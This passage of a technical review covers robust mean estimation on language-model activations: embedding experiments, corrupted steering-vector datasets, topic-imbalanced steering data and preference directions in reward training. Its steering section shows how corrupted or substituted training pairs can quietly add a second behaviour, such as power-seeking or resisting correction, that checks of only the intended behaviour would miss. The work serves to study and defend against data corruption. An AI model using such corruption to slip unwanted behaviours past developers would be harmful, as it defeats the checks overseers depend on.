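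Skewed coordinates affect the medians more than the filters. If the median and the mean differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in every coordinate, the coordinate-wise median is 0.1√4096, or 6.4, away from the mean. That gap is nearly three times the random error with 800 points, and more data would not reduce the gap.

Activations can also cluster by topic, style or length, and a filter may delete a valid cluster, as seems to have happened in the synthetic tests. The geometric median moves towards the largest cluster if the clusters are compact and far apart, but stays close to the mean if they are spread out and overlap.

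### One word with two senses

Anderson and Phillips used ChatGPT to write 400 sentences in which "field" means a piece of land and 400 in which it means a branch of study. They ran the sentences through four language models and took the last layer's vector for the word "field". These vectors have 384 entries in MiniLM, 512 in T5, and 768 in BERT and ALBERT.

The first test used only the land sentences. Nobody knows the true mean of real embeddings, so Anderson and Phillips left out one embedding at a time, estimated the centre from the others, and measured the omitted embedding's distance from that estimate. They averaged the smallest 90% of these distances. No method clearly beat the mean. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched it, while the corrected filter was much worse on all four models. The coordinate-wise median and halving the space were worse on every model except MiniLM.

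Ordinary random error has little effect on this test. With 400 sentences, the median's inefficiency alone would raise the average distance by less than 0.1%. If the coordinate-wise median was noticeably worse even on the larger samples, skewed coordinates are the more likely cause.

In the second test, the land embeddings were the inliers and the study embeddings the outliers. The total stayed at 400 while the share of outliers rose from 0 to 45%, and the target was the mean of all 400 land embeddings. Anderson and Phillips ran similar tests on two other kinds of embedding. One test used 2,048-entry vectors from the image model ResNet-50 for 1,000 photos of cats and dogs, with cats as the inliers. The other used 300-entry vectors for 100 pleasant and unpleasant words from GloVe, an older model that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

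| Method | "Field", four models | Photos | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy scoring, with early halting | Nearly matched the clean mean on all four | Nearly matched the clean mean | Better than the mean |
| Simplified Lee–Valiant | Nearly matched it on three, weaker on MiniLM | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Median of means | Clearly better than the mean on all four | Better than the mean | No clear gain |
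| Halving the space | Better than the mean only at high contamination, and not consistently | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Corrected filter | Far worse than the clean mean on all four | Worse than the mean | Worse than the mean |

The results were nearly the same when the two senses of "field" swapped roles. On photos, Anderson and Phillips also tried samples with many more points than dimensions. Only quantum entropy scoring and median of means clearly beat the mean on these samples, so scarce data can't be the only reason the other methods failed.

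The simplified Lee–Valiant estimator did much better on "field" than on the synthetic cluster in the previous section. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose inliers and outliers are equally spread out around centres a distance D apart, and the rough first estimate is the contaminated mean. On average, an outlier's squared distance from that estimate then exceeds an inlier's by

(1 − 2η)D².

Removing the most distant points works when this gap is large compared with the natural variation in squared distances. The two senses of "field" are probably far enough apart, while photos of cats and dogs may overlap too much. At 45% contamination the gap is only a tenth of D², which could explain the weaker results on MiniLM. The gap also shrinks or reverses if the outliers are packed more tightly than the inliers, as in the synthetic cluster.

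#### Why early halting mattered

Quantum entropy scoring did well only with an added rule Anderson and Phillips call early halting. If the algorithm has removed more than twice the expected share of outliers, it stops and averages the remaining points. This rule almost never took effect on Gaussian data. On real embeddings, valid data can exceed the variance threshold even after rescaling, so without the rule the algorithm keeps deleting points. In tests on MiniLM and BERT without early halting, its error was significantly higher than the mean's on clean data and well above the clean mean's on mixed data. The error also varied much more between runs.

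Early halting barely helped the corrected filter, possibly because the two algorithms delete points differently. Quantum entropy scoring removes a small fixed share in each round, 5% if the developer expects 10% contamination, so the halting rule can stop it after about five rounds. The filter has no such limit per round. If a valid direction has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, about 55% of the points lie more than 3 from the centre, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A single round could then delete most of the data before the halting rule applies. Anderson and Phillips also tried other pruning rules in the filter, but these did not meaningfully improve its results on mixed data. They attribute the failure to scoring points along only the direction of greatest variance.

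With early halting, quantum entropy scoring behaves somewhat like a trimmed mean. It ranks the points by a score and removes the highest-scoring ones, up to a limit. The limit depends on the contamination fraction, which a developer would again have to guess.

### Corrupted steering data

Steering vectors are calculated from means like these. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much bad training data changes the vectors. Each training pair is a prompt with two answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. The steering vector is the mean activation for the first kind of answer minus the mean for the second, so adding it encourages the behaviour and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

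The experiments covered Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The six behaviours were coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, self-preservation and resisting correction. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs, 800 for computing the vector and 200 for testing it. The main score was the average difference between the model's logits (its raw scores before they become probabilities) for the two answers. Anderson and colleagues chose the steering strength using clean data and then kept it fixed.

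They corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs by replacing them with random text, swapping their two labels, or substituting pairs from the dataset for a different behaviour. Steering mostly tolerated all three kinds of corruption up to 10–20% of the data. Beyond that, random text still had little effect, but swapped labels and pairs from another behaviour could weaken steering considerably. Pairs from another behaviour could also make the steered model show that behaviour.

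#### Length and angle

The effects follow from how means combine. Here v is the clean steering vector and w is the vector of the other behaviour. Random text moves both means towards the same point, so the shift cancels in their difference, which becomes (1−η)v. Swapping labels exchanges part of one mean for part of the other and leaves (1−2η)v. Pairs from another behaviour give (1−η)v + ηw. The next table sets η to 0.3 and assumes v and w both have length 1. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between v and w.

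| Corruption of 30% of the pairs | New vector | Component along v | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.7v | 0.70 | 1 |
| Swapped labels | 0.4v | 0.40 | 1 |
| Opposed behaviour, correlation −0.67 | 0.7v + 0.3w | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Related behaviour, correlation 0.80 | 0.7v + 0.3w | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern. Random text and swapped labels shortened the vector but barely changed its direction, while pairs from another behaviour changed both its length and direction. The table lists their correlations for coordination with other AIs paired with resisting correction (−0.67) and with seeking power (0.80).

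Swapped labels shorten the steering vector, but a developer can compensate by increasing the steering strength. Anderson and colleagues point out that tuning the strength would make steering almost immune to swapped labels. However, increasing the strength also amplifies random error. With 40% of labels swapped, only a fifth of v remains, so restoring its length multiplies the random error by five.

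A change of angle is harder to notice. With the related behaviour in the table, the vector has turned by only 11 degrees and still steers well towards the intended behaviour. In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues planted outliers directly among the activations to turn the vector by chosen angles. Steering weakened as the angle grew but still worked within a fairly wide cone around the original direction. Corrupted vectors also had little effect on a 100-question test of general knowledge. A developer who checked only the intended behaviour and general ability could therefore miss the second behaviour.

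The results were mostly similar across the three models. In a few cases, though, pairs from another behaviour weakened the intended behaviour in Mistral and OLMo without strengthening the behaviour they came from.

#### What the Lee–Valiant estimator recovered

Anderson and colleagues then replaced each of the two means with the Lee–Valiant estimator. This changed almost nothing on clean data. With up to 30% random-text corruption, steering was indistinguishable from steering with only the inliers. With swapped labels, it came close to inlier-only steering except at 40% corruption. Most of this improvement came from restoring the vector's length, since its angle was about the same as with the plain mean. When the other behaviour pointed the opposite way, the estimator largely prevented the loss of the intended behaviour and the gain of the unwanted one.

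The plain mean lost less steering performance when the contaminating data came from a related behaviour. In several cases the extra data even improved steering, perhaps because they made the vector more general. The Lee–Valiant estimator usually still reduced the unwanted behaviour, but it often slightly weakened the intended one. In the worst example, wealth-seeking data contained pairs about seeking power, and the two behaviours have a correlation of 0.77. The estimator's vector was closer to the power-seeking direction than the plain mean's was. Anderson and colleagues explain that the estimator misclassified inliers as outliers and reduced their weight.

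The formula for the gap in squared distances is consistent with this failure. If the activations for two behaviours have similar means, D is small, and the spread of each group mostly determines which points lie farthest from the centre. If the wealth-seeking pairs are the more varied group, a distance rule will remove them first. Random text is probably the easiest case because its activations are far from those of ordinary answers.

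#### Why the other estimators changed so little

Median of means, quantum entropy scoring and a coordinate-wise pruning method all did worse than Lee–Valiant, and most gave almost the same steering performance as the corrupted mean. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers.

Anderson and colleagues also tried subtracting the two activations within each pair before taking a robust mean of the differences. The order of these steps makes no difference with the plain mean. With robust estimators, subtracting first brought no consistent improvement and usually removed less of the outliers' effect. This is plausibly because datasets about different behaviours also differ in subject matter, which could help identify the outliers. Both answers in a pair share the same subject, so subtracting one from the other removes that clue.

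Anderson and colleagues repeated some tests with 8,068 training pairs, about ten times as many as before. The results varied less between runs, but corruption still did real damage and the Lee–Valiant estimator still corrected only part of it. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 entries per activation, so this test had more points than dimensions, but still far fewer points than the roughly 300,000 that the theory requires at 10% contamination.

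### Why the two studies disagree

Quantum entropy scoring was the best method on embeddings but was often inactive on steering data. Anderson and colleagues believe that the steering data are too far from Gaussian, and that having more dimensions than points makes the problem worse. They did not test this explanation, and it fits only part of the evidence, because the embeddings of "field" weren't Gaussian either, and those from BERT and ALBERT also had more dimensions than points.

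Non-Gaussian data should also cause the opposite failure. For 800 vectors with 3,072 entries, the corrected threshold is about 11. Valid data rescaled to an average variance of 1 stay below this threshold only if no direction holds more than about 0.36% of the total variance. Among the models Chakraborty and colleagues measured, even the one with the most evenly spread variance had about 1% in a single coordinate. Quantum entropy scoring should therefore have detected too much variance, as it did on embeddings without early halting.

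A difference in scale could explain why the algorithm detected no outliers. Anderson and Phillips rescaled their embeddings before applying the threshold. Anderson and colleagues report using the earlier study's default settings, but they don't mention rescaling. If they left the activations in their original units, the threshold of 11 would be arbitrary. In a layer where the total variance is below 11, no direction could exceed the threshold, whatever outliers the layer contained. This is a guess, but multiplying all the activations by ten and rerunning the algorithm would be an easy way to check it.

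The Lee–Valiant estimator has no threshold to miss. It always reduces the influence of the most distant points, whether or not they look suspicious. Quantum entropy scoring with early halting did something similar on embeddings, since it probably kept deleting until it reached its limit. Both successes may therefore come from removing or downweighting a preset share of points, and not from detecting contamination. (The steering study describes the version of Lee–Valiant that reduces the weight of distant points, not the simplified one.)

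The order of the data may explain why median of means helped with embeddings but not with steering. Anderson and colleagues chose the pairs to corrupt at random, whereas the study embeddings may have been consecutive, as may the outliers in the synthetic tests.

The studies also measure success differently. The embedding tests measure an estimate's distance from a known mean, so any reduction in that distance improves the result. Steering works over a range of angles, so an estimator could bring the steering vector noticeably closer to the clean one with little effect on behaviour.

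### When one topic dominates the data

Sometimes every example is valid but the mix is unbalanced. If a developer builds a steering vector for a writing style from examples that are mostly about cooking, the vector will also push the model towards cooking, unless the comparison examples are about cooking equally often. In that case, the topic cancels in the difference between the two sets.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this problem using ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They sorted the examples into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one group. AxBench scores range from 0 to 2 and combine how clearly the text expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction, and how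 fluent it is.

The basic vector in this experiment was the concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means. Its score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one. The cosine between this vector and the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction.

A robust mean would probably have made things worse. The dominant topic has 90% of the examples, so the other 10% look like outliers. Removing them would leave only the dominant topic. Xenos and colleagues did not compare any robust estimators, so this remains untested.

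Their remedy is to project the vector onto a smaller set of directions. For each concept c, they compute a scatter matrix S_c, which measures how far its activations lie from the overall centre in every direction. For the target concept t, they then form

S_t − r × (average scatter of the other concepts),

where r sets how strongly variation in the other concepts counts against a direction. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the target varies much more than the others do. The method keeps the part of the steering vector that lies in these directions and discards the rest. Topics vary within the other concepts too, so the projection tends to remove them without any topic labels.

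Projection gave a score of 0.543 on the skewed data and reduced the cosine with the topic direction to 0.071. When Xenos and colleagues used topic labels to remove the topic direction exactly, the score was 0.583. Projection therefore achieved about 86% of this ideal correction's improvement over the basic vector.

This was a small experiment with one planted imbalance, but projection also helped on ordinary data. On AxBench, it raised the score of standard difference-of-means steering by 0.28 to 0.36 points across three language models. Some of that gain may come from removing accidental imbalances. The full method beat the other activation-based methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked better on AxBench.

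Projection needs other concepts for comparison. Adding five to ten gave most of the benefit, and scores declined slightly when the number rose from 20 to 50. The method can remove a topic only if that topic varies among the comparison concepts. It may discard too much when a comparison concept is closely related to the target. For example, if power-seeking were a comparison concept for wealth-seeking, the projection might remove part of what the two share.

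### Preference directions and reward models

The closest test on preference data comes from reinforcement learning. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) takes two answers to the same prompt and subtracts the hidden state of the lower-reward answer from that of the higher-reward one. Each difference is a direction that should point towards better answers. The hidden states come from the language model being trained, not from a reward model.

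The cosines between the raw directions and their average were widely scattered around zero, so Zhou and colleagues train a small network to map the directions into a space where it can tell them apart from their reverses. After this step, nearly 90% of the directions had a cosine above 0.8 with the consensus. The training objective encourages this alignment, but the network also typically classified over 85% of held-out dialogue pairs and 97% of held-out mathematics pairs correctly. The algorithm then replaces answers whose directions deviate most from the consensus with other answers to the same prompt.

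The consensus is a mean of directions, each weighted by the difference between the two rewards. Every direction has length 1, which limits its influence much as the geometric median does. The weights are all equal when rewards are pass/fail, but with graded rewards, one huge erroneous score could still dominate the consensus.

The method raised average accuracy on mathematics from 39.8% to 40.4% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 54.8% to 55.9% for one with 4 billion. When Zhou and colleagues flipped 5% of the rewards for the smaller model, its accuracy was 38.2% with the method and 37.0% without it. The flipped rewards were also concentrated among the answers with the most unusual directions, which is better evidence that the directions carry useful information. The accuracy gain depends heavily on the threshold for calling an answer an outlier. Of the five thresholds tested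 on mathematics with the smaller model, one gave the reported 40.4% and the other four gave 39.5% to 39.9%, about the same as ordinary training.

None of the studies covered here tests a median, a spectral filter or any other robust centre on a reward model's hidden states or on vectors that represent individual annotators' preferences. The steering results may not carry over to either. Hong and colleagues found that the differences between winners' and losers' hidden states in reward models have a long right tail, so a few long vectors could dominate their mean. A distance-based rule would remove those vectors first, but they might come from either mislabelled comparisons or unusually clear preferences. An experiment could distinguish the two by flipping a known share of the labels and checking which comparisons each rule removes.
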